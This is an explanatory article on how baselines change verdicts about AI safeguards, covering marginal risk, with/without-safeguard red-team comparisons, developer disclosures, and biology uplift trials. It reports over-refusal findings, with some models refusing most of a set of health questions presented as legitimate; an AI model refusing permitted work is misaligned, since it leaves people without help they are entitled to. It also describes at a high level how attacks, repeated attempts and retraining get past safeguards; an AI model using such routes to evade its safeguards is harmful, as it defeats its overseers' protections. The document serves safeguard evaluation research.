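# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when evaluating AI safeguards

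## What a baseline is and how it changes the verdict on a safeguard

A safeguard on an AI system is a measure that limits harmful output from the system or harmful use of it. For example, a developer can train a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to refuse certain requests. It can also use a classifier, a separate model that labels text as permitted or forbidden, to check requests and answers, and block what the classifier flags. Other safeguards act on the user, such as an account ban or a referral to a crisis line for someone who writes about suicide. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an assistant is safe enough to release. The hypothetical developer in the paper combines six such measures, including cash rewards for people who report ways around the others.

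Whether a safeguard works depends on what an evaluator compares it with. The guarded system is the assistant with its safeguards, and the unguarded system is the same assistant without them (called "pre-mitigation" or "helpful-only" in many papers). The counterfactual baseline is the real or imagined situation with which the evaluator compares the guarded system's outcomes.

The choice of baseline is easy to overlook, and it can reverse a finding. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from biosecurity. Open language models, whose developers publish the model files for anyone to download, can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. This looks like a failure when compared with a model that refuses to answer. But the same information was already on the public internet, so the model may add very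 little compared with what a person could find using a search engine. Researchers who don't state their baseline can draw opposite conclusions from the same output.

### Absolute risk and marginal risk

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people counts as 5 expected deaths. Absolute risk is the total expected harm in a given situation. Some industries limit risk directly. US aviation, for example, sets a limit that doesn't depend on the record of other aircraft. The probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

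Marginal risk is the difference in expected harm between a situation and a stated baseline. AI developers increasingly use marginal risk, partly because catastrophes are so rare and so dependent on circumstances that nobody has the data to estimate total risk reliably. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. They also list possible baselines: human performance on the task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. A marginal risk is therefore almost meaningless without a named baseline, yet a review of developers' safety policies, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

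According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, older safety-critical industries distinguish inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. They then judge the result against acceptance criteria fixed in advance. Marginal risk also has precedents, such as the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. In AI, Ziosi and colleagues warn, baselines differ between developers and move over time, so absolute risk could climb across the whole field while each separate comparison looks acceptable.

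### Only one situation is ever observable

The statistician Paul Holland set out the underlying difficulty forty years ago. The effect of a cause, Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, pointed out, is always relative to another cause. For a treatment t, a control c and a single unit u (a person, say), the effect is the difference between two outcomes:

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

We can observe what happens to someone with an intervention or without it, but not both. A child who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend it on the old one, so nobody will see what difference the new course made to that child. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

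When an assistant refuses to tell a user how to make a poison, no log can show what the user would have done with an answer. The user may have been writing a novel, or might have tried to make the poison and failed. The user may also have found the recipe elsewhere ten minutes later. This is called displacement, when people turn to another source after a safeguard stops them. The number of refusals is therefore a poor proxy for the number of harms prevented. Anyone who claims that a safeguard prevented harm is claiming to know how much harm would have occurred without it, which has to be estimated.

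Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that the unit stays the same from one trial to the next, as a scientist does with well-understood laboratory equipment. AI evaluators can send the same request to the same model with the classifier on and with it off, and treat the pair as two trials of one unit. This gives a good comparison of outputs but doesn't measure what people do with them. The second way is to compare the averages of two groups, ideally formed at random. Both ways rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. For a dangerous capability, neither can measure what matters most, the harm that would occur without the safeguard, because no responsible developer would release an unguarded system to half a country to see how many people were hurt.

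The rest has to be modelled. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. Analysts first estimate the risk in a world without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimate how much risk the models add.

### Five quantities and a worked example

Let R stand for the expected harm in a population over a fixed period. Five versions of it cover the comparisons that evaluators make.

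- **R(none)** is the expected harm if people have no AI system but keep their other resources, such as internet search. This is the unaided baseline.
- **R(pre)** is the expected harm if the developer deploys the unguarded system. This is the no-safeguard baseline.
- **R(post)** is the expected harm if the developer deploys the guarded system.
- **R(other)** is the expected harm if people use the other AI systems already on offer. This is the available-AI baseline.
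- **R(ideal)** is the expected harm under the ideal standard, meaning the best response or lowest harm that evaluators hold to be possible, whether or not any system achieves it.

R(none), R(pre) and R(post) correspond to the three deployment scenarios in Clymer and colleagues' model, which has R(post) − R(none) as its final output.

Each R counts all relevant harm in the population, whatever its source. If an evaluator counted only harm that involved the AI system, R(none) would be zero by definition, and R(post) would exclude harm done by a user who was refused and then used a library book instead. All five R values also need to use the same population, period and definition of harm for the differences between them to be meaningful.

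Suppose a population suffers 50 harms a year with the guarded system. It would suffer 70 with the unguarded system, 40 if nobody had AI, and 15 under the ideal standard. The ideal can be lower than the no-AI baseline because a very good assistant might prevent harms that would happen without any AI, for instance by connecting someone in a crisis with help in time.

The safeguard averts 70 − 50 = 20 harms a year, which is 29% of the 70 harms under the unguarded system. It is also 67% of the 30 harms that the unguarded system adds to the 40 that occur without AI. Even with the safeguard, deployment results in 50 − 40 = 10 more harms a year than no AI, and 50 − 15 = 35 more than in the ideal case. Using the same four figures, a developer could correctly announce that its safeguard removes two thirds of the harm its system would otherwise add, and a critic could correctly reply that people are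 worse off than before the system existed and that most of the remaining harm is avoidable.

### Which contrast informs which decision

The disagreement between developer and critic goes away once it is clear what each figure is for.

| Contrast | In the invented example | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| R(pre) − R(post) | 20 harms averted | Whether to add the safeguard |
| R(post) − R(none) | 10 harms added | Whether to deploy the system at all |
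| R(post) − R(other) | Depends on the rival systems | Whether to match a rival |
| R(post) − R(ideal) | 35 harms above the ideal | How much improvement remains possible |

A developer should weigh the 20 harms averted against the safeguard's drawbacks, including the legitimate requests it blocks, but the averted harms are not a reason to deploy the system. Suppose, with more extreme invented numbers, that R(none) is still 40 but the system would cause 700 harms a year without the safeguard and causes 100 with it. The safeguard now averts 600 harms a year, or 86% of the total, and looks far more effective than before. It averts so many because the unguarded system is so dangerous, and deployment now adds 60 harms a year instead of 10.

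For the deployment decision, the baseline is people who do without the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a small example from the evaluation of contract bids, comparing a human working with an AI system to two humans working together. Across 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with AI. A gap that small supports little more than the claim that using AI is no worse, and inconsistency is only a proxy for harm, since the exercise had no record of the right decisions. Even a solid estimate of R(post) − R(none) would not settle whether to deploy. Kapoor and colleagues say their own framework for marginal risk has no way to weigh risks against benefits and leaves out the downsides of withholding a model.

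R(none) describes the alternative to deployment only if people would otherwise go without AI. If they would use a competitor's product instead, the realistic alternative is R(other). The guarded system then lowers harm by 10 a year if R(other) is 60, but raises it by 5 if R(other) is 45. Koessler and colleagues observed that for many AI risks it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and if so, whether it should include the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. This problem does not arise for harms that could not occur without advanced AI, such as a system escaping human control, because R(none) is then zero and the marginal risk over the unaided baseline equals the absolute risk.

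The gap to the ideal can show where more work might help. It depends on a judgement of what is possible, so a stricter evaluator who put R(ideal) at 5 would report a gap of 45 for the same system.

### Ratios, differences and percentages

A risk difference subtracts one risk from another and is in units of harm, such as cases per year. A risk ratio divides one risk by another, so it has no units and doesn't show how common the harm is. UC Davis' *A Definition of Causal Effect*, a set of notes on a causal-inference textbook, gives an example in which 3 people in a million develop a condition with some treatment and 1 in a million develops it without. The ratio is 3 and the difference is 2 per million, so the same finding can be described as "triples the risk" or "two extra cases in a million". The second description is more useful to one person, but for a product with 100 million users it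 still means 200 extra cases, if the same rates hold.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in risk from AI in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase does more harm when the baseline is higher. In their example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because many more people die of heart attacks.

In the main example, the 20 harms the safeguard prevents are 29% of the total under the unguarded system, 67% of the excess over no AI, and 36% of the distance from the unguarded system to the ideal. Percentages are often quoted without their denominators, and then "reduces harm by 67%" and "reduces harm by 29%" sound like findings about two different safeguards.

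Each denominator also has a weakness. The share of total harm averted depends on background harm that the AI system does not cause. Suppose the population suffers 400 harms a year without AI instead of 40, and the system still adds 30 without the safeguard and 10 with it, so that R(pre) is 430 and R(post) is 410. The safeguard still averts 20 harms, or 67% of the excess, but this is now under 5% of the total.

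The share of the excess has the opposite problem, because it depends on R(none), which is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. If the evidence only narrows R(none) to between 30 and 50, the excess could be anywhere from 40 to 20, and the safeguard could remove anywhere from half of it to all of it. The harm that deployment adds could then be anywhere from 20 a year to zero. The number of harms averted stays at 20, because R(pre) − R(post) doesn't include R(none). If the system without the safeguard leaves people no worse off than having no AI, the excess is zero or negative and the percentage is meaningless, even though the safeguard may still be averting harm.

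## Comparing with the same system without its safeguards

The most direct way to find out what a safeguard does is to remove it and repeat the test. Testers send the same set of harmful requests to the system with and without the safeguard, and a person or a program marks each answer as harmful or not. Researchers call the share of requests that get a harmful answer the attack success rate. The difference between the two rates is the safeguard's measured effect. If the unguarded system gives harmful answers to 80 out of 100 requests and the guarded system to 20, the safeguard prevents 60 harmful answers, a 75% reduction.

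This difference is a proxy for R(pre) − R(post), since it counts harmful answers rather than the harm that R measures. It also depends heavily on which requests, unguarded system and grader the testers use.

### The requests

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared several safeguards with an undefended model. The undefended model gave harmful answers to 7% of plain harmful requests, 32% under one type of attack, and 74% under another. A safeguard tested only on the plain requests could therefore have lowered the rate by at most 7 percentage points. Under the strongest attack, a guard model that screened requests before the assistant saw them blocked almost everything. Five of the six other safeguards left the attack success rate within the undefended model's 95% confidence interval (69% to 79%), so the test could not clearly distinguish them from no safeguard.

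Real attackers also adjust to the safeguard they face. Evaluators imitate this by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to get harmful output from a system. For a fair comparison, the red team should put the same effort into attacking the system with and without its safeguard. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) did this for SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools). The testers first developed attacks against agents with no guard, then repeated the process against the finished guard with the same settings and number of attempts. Attack success fell in all six risk categories, but a single average would hide how much the drops varied. Attack success fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for "specification integrity".

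Unequal attack effort can even make a safeguard look harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a prompt that encouraged the model to refuse produced a slightly higher attack success rate than no safeguard. The paper cautions against concluding that the prompt helped attackers, because the search for attacks on the defended models started from the results of the undefended run and continued for longer.

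### The unguarded system

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. Such a model may never have existed, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. In that case, the developer has to build a "helpful-only" version for the test.

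Outside researchers rarely have access to a system without its safeguards, so they usually measure the effect of adding another safeguard to an ordinary model. The undefended model that answered only 7% of plain harmful requests was probably an ordinary model with its refusal training still in place. This baseline is fine for deciding whether to add one more safeguard, but it understates the combined effect of all the safeguards.

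The opposite error is to credit a safeguard with refusals that would have happened anyway. If a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests by itself and 90 with a filter, the filter accounts for only 30 of the 90 refusals.

Testers can also give a safeguard information that it would not have in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined ECSO, a defence that includes a second check for harmful content. The attackers had disguised their requests, but in one version of the test the check could read the original wording. In that version, the defence appeared to cut attack success by 63 percentage points for one type of disguise on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the check could read only what the attacker had sent, the cut was 3 points. In four of seven such pairs of tests, the realistic version showed no significant effect. Seven pairs are too few to say how much such tests generally exaggerate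 a safeguard's effect, as the paper acknowledges.

### The grader

Evaluators often don't define "harmful" themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness, while only five developed their own. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the grading model. The instructions to these models ranged from a one-line request for a 1–5 score to a detailed set of rules.

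Fourteen of the papers used software that searches for stock refusal phrases. This test is easy to run, but a response can contain an apology followed by the dangerous instructions, or an offer to help followed by nonsense. A safeguard that mainly changes the wording of answers could therefore score very well on this test.

Using the same grader for both systems doesn't necessarily cancel out its errors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the grading model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. It refused most often when an attack had worked, presumably because those answers were the most harmful. For the undefended model under the strongest attack, 28 of 300 answers had no grade, so the attack success rate could be from 66% to 75% depending on how the researchers counted them. The results with the guard model had no such gaps under that attack, because the guard blocked nearly everything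 before it reached the grader. Counting the ungraded answers as harmless would have lowered the undefended rate to 66%, from the paper's estimate of 74%, and made the guard look 8 points less effective.

### Effort instead of success rates

A success rate can miss a large part of what a safeguard does. Suppose an unguarded system gives a dangerous answer in one minute, and the guarded system gives the same answer after two weeks of skilled work. A red team with a month would report success against both, but many people would give up long before two weeks.

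The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has therefore worked on measuring effort. It had already published its Principles for Safeguard Evaluation to make safeguard tests more rigorous. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it still had to decide what to measure and what result would be good enough for a given level of risk. Its approach draws on the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which AISI helped to write. In that example, a red team estimates how much effort a malicious user would need to get past the safeguards. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the team tests the parts separately and combines the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow people down. A separate model then converts that delay into a level of risk.

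The estimate also goes out of date. People find new ways around safeguards after release, and AISI expects more people to try. The example developer therefore keeps testing or pays outsiders to report weaknesses. If the estimated risk becomes too high, the developer strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment.

### What developers disclose

Developers are best placed to make this comparison because they have both versions of the system, but few published one in early 2025. Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reviewed six developers' reports on dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons.

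| Developer and models | Unguarded system | Guarded system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | No results |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No results | Results, but no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence, with no indication of which version Meta tested | The same sentence |
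| Alibaba, Qwen | No results | A brief test of compliance with harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | No results | No results |

Even the developers that tested an unguarded version did not always describe it clearly. Anthropic didn't say how often its "low-refusal" models still refused. Meta described some models in its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but they still refused some requests. Independent evaluators could not supply the missing details, because they mostly had access only to the guarded systems.

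Bowen and colleagues want both sets of results because each can mislead without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request may look safe, but its underlying abilities would matter if someone stole it or retrained it to stop refusing. It may be suitable to offer through the developer's own servers but not to release for download. A model that refuses very little may be safe for now if it has no dangerous knowledge, but the next, more capable model could be dangerous if its refusals are just as weak.

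Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning on four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They had no versions without safeguards, so they tested the models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the knowledge test, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but scored lower on the knowledge test, at 55% and 45% respectively.

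The exercise shows why two models with similar knowledge can need different treatment, but it doesn't measure the effect of any safeguard. Knowledge scores and compliance rates measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The researchers describe their cut-offs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, as arbitrary.

Regulators could require this comparison. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for developers to compare a model's risk with and without its safeguards. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, did not explicitly require this comparison.

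Newer disclosures make more specific claims, though outsiders still can't check many of them. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) identified 56 safety claims in selected sections of the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) Outsiders could test 29 of the claims by sending prompts to the model (20 of Anthropic's 31 and 9 of OpenAI's 25). Six of the other claims concerned a component or configuration separate from the deployed system. Outsiders have the same problem when they try to verify a safeguard's effect, because they can send prompts to the guarded system but not to the unguarded one.

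### The previous model as the baseline

Developers sometimes compare a new model with their previous one instead. Google, for example, reported that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than its predecessors. Bowen and colleagues criticised the claim because Google gave no refusal rates and no detailed account of its method.

Comparing a new model with the previous one is reasonable when the decision is whether to replace the old model. If the new model gives fewer harmful answers to the same requests, users who switch will probably see fewer of them. But the two models differ in training and ability as well as safeguards, and the old model had safeguards too, so the comparison cannot show what the new safeguards contribute.

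Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 test requests and the new one to 4. The developer can truthfully announce a 60% reduction. But if the new model would give 90 harmful answers without its safeguards, those safeguards are preventing 86, and their failure would be far more serious than a reader would expect from the 60% figure. The four remaining answers could also be more dangerous than the earlier ten if the new model knows more chemistry. The percentage also depends on how the old model performed. If it had given 40 harmful answers, the developer could announce a 90% reduction for the same new model.

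The choice of test requests can exaggerate the improvement further. Language models' answers usually vary somewhat at random, so a model may handle a request badly once and well the next time. If testers select requests because the old model handled them badly, some of those failures will have been bad luck. The old model would probably do better on a second attempt, so part of the new model's apparent improvement would have nothing to do with its safeguards.

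Google's statistic has another weakness, since a model can refuse more often simply by refusing more legitimate requests.

### What the safeguard costs

The unguarded system is also the right baseline for measuring how much a safeguard reduces usefulness. Testers can send legitimate requests to both versions and count the useful answers lost when the safeguard is on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, reports how much a classifier called Llama Guard 3 reduced policy violations and increased false refusals in each of several languages, compared with the same model without it. Developers can turn the classifier on only for particular types of harm, which lets them avoid extra refusals where the benefit is small.

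Most research on over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, tests only guarded systems. In the largest study of health questions, *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Kimi K2, to rewrite 2,306 harmful health requests from existing datasets as supposedly harmless ones. They kept the 31,920 prompts that at least four of seven moderation models classified as harmless, and tested 30 models on them.

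Of the hardest 1,000 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 66.8%, its open model GPT-OSS-120B 81.1%, Claude Opus 4.1 50.1%, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 0.1%. If ordinary patients had asked these questions, the first three models would have failed a large share of those patients.

There are good reasons not to read the figures that way. The hardest set consists of prompts that at least 10 of the same 30 models had refused, so high refusal rates were inevitable. The researchers also detected refusals by keyword, which has the weaknesses described above. More importantly, some of the prompts may not be legitimate. The researchers told Kimi K2 to keep the original intention while avoiding language that would trigger moderation, and human reviewers checked only how the researchers had categorised a sample of the harmful originals. Fifteen models refused a supposedly harmless request for a way to change the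 colours in skin images so that they "buttress an illusory melanocytic story". They may have been right, since this sounds like a request to fake medical evidence about a mole.

A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee useful answers. Zhang and colleagues had another model judge whether responses were safe and at least partly helpful. About 70% of Qwen-Max's responses to the hardest prompts passed. Meditron-7B, a specialised medical model, refused only 6.9% of those prompts, but fewer than 10% of its responses passed. Removing every safeguard from a model like that would help its users very little. To find out how many good answers the safeguards prevented, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to run each model without them as well. The harm to a patient who is refused an answer also depends on where else they can get one.

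### From fewer harmful answers to less harm

Comparing a system with and without its safeguard can isolate the safeguard's effect on answers better than any other baseline, if testers use suitable requests, put equal effort into testing both versions and use a reliable grader. But a system can remain dangerous even when the safeguard cuts harmful answers by a large percentage.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian et al. (2026) tested SAFEHOLD, a method for preserving a model's refusals when someone trains it further on harmful material. They trained five code-writing models on harmful examples, with and without SAFEHOLD, and tested them on three sets of requests for harmful code. The average attack success rate was 95.08% without SAFEHOLD and 23.05% with it, a 76% reduction, though the defended models still complied with nearly one in four harmful requests. Every combination of model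 and test showed a large improvement.

For someone who can try repeatedly, the protection is weaker than 76% suggests. If each attempt had an independent 23% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be

1 − 0.77⁵ ≈ 73%

Without the defence, a user would almost certainly succeed within five attempts. The safeguard would therefore reduce the chance of getting the code by about 27%, although it cuts the success rate of each attempt by 76%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which real attempts are not. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse a reworded version, so the defence would probably do better. The calculation still shows why a rate per request is a poor guide to what a persistent user can achieve.

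Counting answers also treats every harmful answer as equally bad. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends considering severity as well as likelihood. Suppose an unguarded system gives 90 mildly harmful answers, each with a severity of 1, and 10 very dangerous ones, each with a severity of 100. The total severity is 1,090. A safeguard that blocks all the mild answers and none of the dangerous ones cuts the number of harmful answers by 90%, but it cuts the total severity by only about 8%, to 1,000.

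*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between scores and real use, based on interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks in universities and companies. The developers said it was hard to get human raters to agree on what is unsafe, and they were unsure how to make results hold outside the test. Five interviews can't show how common these views are, but both problems affect the comparison. If raters disagree about which answers are harmful, they will also disagree about how many a safeguard prevents.

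Comparing answers can underestimate safeguards too. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model itself and don't cover everything else a developer does, such as restricting access and monitoring use after release. An account ban, for example, works by preventing a user from sending more requests. It doesn't change the answer to the user's first dangerous request, so a test that sends each request once would show no benefit from the ban.

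## Comparing with people who have no AI

An uplift trial measures uplift, or how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers run these trials because counting harmful answers doesn't show whether people could act on them, or could have managed without them. They give the system to one group, withhold it from another, and compare how well both groups do the same task. The difference between the groups is a proxy for R(pre) − R(none) if the system is unguarded, and for R(post) − R(none) if it is guarded.

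Researchers also use this design to study health-advice and therapy chatbots. Most trials of dangerous capabilities, though, concern biological weapons, because developers worry that AI could give a novice an expert's knowledge.

### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The trial tested whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston through universities, social media and community events, and accepted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. About four in five were undergraduates.

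An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with LLMs and 76 to a group without. Random assignment means the groups should differ only by chance in talent, motivation and background, so a large gap in their results is probably due to the AI.

Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks, scientific databases and video sites. The LLM group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, with no technical help from staff.

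Researchers should choose the main outcome in advance, so that they can't pick whichever result looks best. Hong and colleagues registered theirs before the trial began. It was the completion of three core tasks out of five, which together model the production of a virus. They loosened one success criterion after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group. The staff who assessed the work also didn't know which group it came from. The participants knew their own group, because there is no placebo for an AI assistant.

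The last step is the estimate. Suppose 20 out of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 out of 100 without. The difference is 10 percentage points and the risk ratio is 2. Some studies report an odds ratio instead, which compares successes per failure in each group:

(20 ÷ 80) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) = 2.25

An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio, so it sounds more dramatic if readers mistake one for the other.

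People who drop out should stay in the analysis, because excluding them would make a group look better if its weakest members had left. In the laboratory trial, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them all as not having finished.

### What "no AI" means

The control group always has some help, and the measured uplift depends on what the study allows its members to use. In an invented example, 20% of people succeed with an AI assistant and ordinary internet access.

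| What the control group may use | Controls who succeed | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 18 points |
| Internet search, with AI answers removed | 10% | 10 points |
| Internet search, including AI answers | 14% | 6 points |
| Internet search and an expert to ask | 40% | −20 points |

Most trials use some form of internet search as the baseline, since almost everyone has it. Hong and colleagues blocked email, messaging and the AI answers that search engines now display, and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. These restrictions suit the case they had in mind, a novice working without outside help, but the result probably overstates what AI adds for someone who has a knowledgeable friend.

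As search engines have built in AI answers, a control group with those answers blocked represents a situation that fewer and fewer people are in. It is still the right control group for measuring what AI as a whole has added, because a group that gets AI answers already has part of the effect.

Researchers can also fail to enforce the baseline they chose. If some controls secretly use AI, their group does better than it should and the measured effect shrinks. Let c be the share of controls who get the full benefit of AI. Then:

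measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

If some people in the control group use AI anyway, a system that gives uplift will look safer than it is. For example, if 20% of people succeed with AI and 10% without it, and 30% of the control group use it, the control group's success rate rises to 13% and the measured difference falls from 10 percentage points to 7. Random error, by contrast, can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

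In the laboratory trial, participants worked on laptops and phones that the study supplied, with AI sites blocked on both the devices and the network. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 controls said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study, in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if all four had got the full benefit, c would be only about 5%, and excluding them didn't change any conclusions. Participants may have under-reported their AI use.

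Keeping AI away from people is harder when they work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that they solved on screen. Controls had to use the search engine's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI answers, and the study's own platform logged every use of an LLM. The researchers could not rule out LLM use outside it, but most participants on the written tasks were hourly staff who worked in person and earned nothing extra for a good score.

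The measured effect can also shrink if people in the group with AI make little use of it. Some people in the laboratory trial hardly used the LLMs, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image to one. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to AI, which may be smaller than the effect on someone determined to exploit it. But on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, heavier users did no better than lighter ones.

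### Few successes in the laboratory

Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from LLMs cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to LLMs multiplying it by about two and a half. If two more people in the LLM group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

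Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting far higher completion rates, 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference.

The result is more informative as a difference in percentage points. A rough calculation from the same counts gives a 95% interval from about 10 points worse with LLMs to about 7 points better. This interval excludes the 22-point improvement in the original plan. Eight weeks with mid-2025 models clearly didn't make most novices capable of the core tasks, but the models could still have doubled a small chance of success. That would matter for a catastrophic harm that many people could attempt, though it might not matter much for an ordinary one.

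The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result is modest evidence of a small benefit and stronger evidence against a large one.

Other results suggest a small benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the controls, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but these 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones.

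The trial can't show whether anyone could carry out a whole project, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did each task separately.

### Large gains on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues found a much bigger effect. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some with short answers and some involving hours of coding. Ten of the novices had no science background and alternated between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and typically did one task each, either with or without LLMs. People could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

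Novices with LLMs did better than the controls on seven of the eight sets. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% for the controls and just over 17% for the novices with LLMs, or about three and a half times as high. This is still a large gain, although the assisted novices got most answers wrong.

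The exception was a long virology task, where the controls scored 0.58 and the LLM group 0.53. Everyone doing that task received the key scientific paper at the start. The researchers suspect that this removed most of the LLM group's advantage, because nobody had to find the paper. If they are right, the materials given to controls can greatly affect the result.

For four of the sets, the researchers also had scores from experts who worked without LLMs. Assisted novices beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices scored 0.05 alone and 0.28 with LLMs, and experts scored 0.22. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time, which may explain some of the gap.

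The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while assisted novices scored 0.25. A trial with inexperienced users may therefore understate the uplift that the same models would give people who had learned when to rely on them.

The models in this trial had their usual safeguards. According to the paper's summary, 89.6% of participants with LLMs reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, meaning information with both legitimate and harmful uses. The underlying result is weaker, because a language model coded what participants had written, and these participants simply gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Someone who never mentions a safeguard may have defeated it easily, or may have asked nothing that triggered it. The paper concludes that current safeguards hardly reduce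 dangerous use in biology, but the trial had no group with the safeguards removed. If such a group had scored 40% instead of 17%, the safeguards would have been lowering scores substantially without participants noticing.

### Why the two trials disagree

Safeguards can't explain the gap, because the classifiers were off in the trial with the smaller effect. The trials also used models from roughly the same period, including some of the same ones.

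The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. An LLM can answer a written question directly, and the user only has to recognise a good answer. In a laboratory, the user also has to carry out the advice by hand, and notice and fix problems. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People with LLMs requested materials sooner than the controls, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

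The two studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang, Knight and colleagues scored each problem, so an improvement on any of them counted. The laboratory study's main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which someone could miss by failing at the final step. This explains why the LLM group's lead at intermediate steps didn't show up in the main result.

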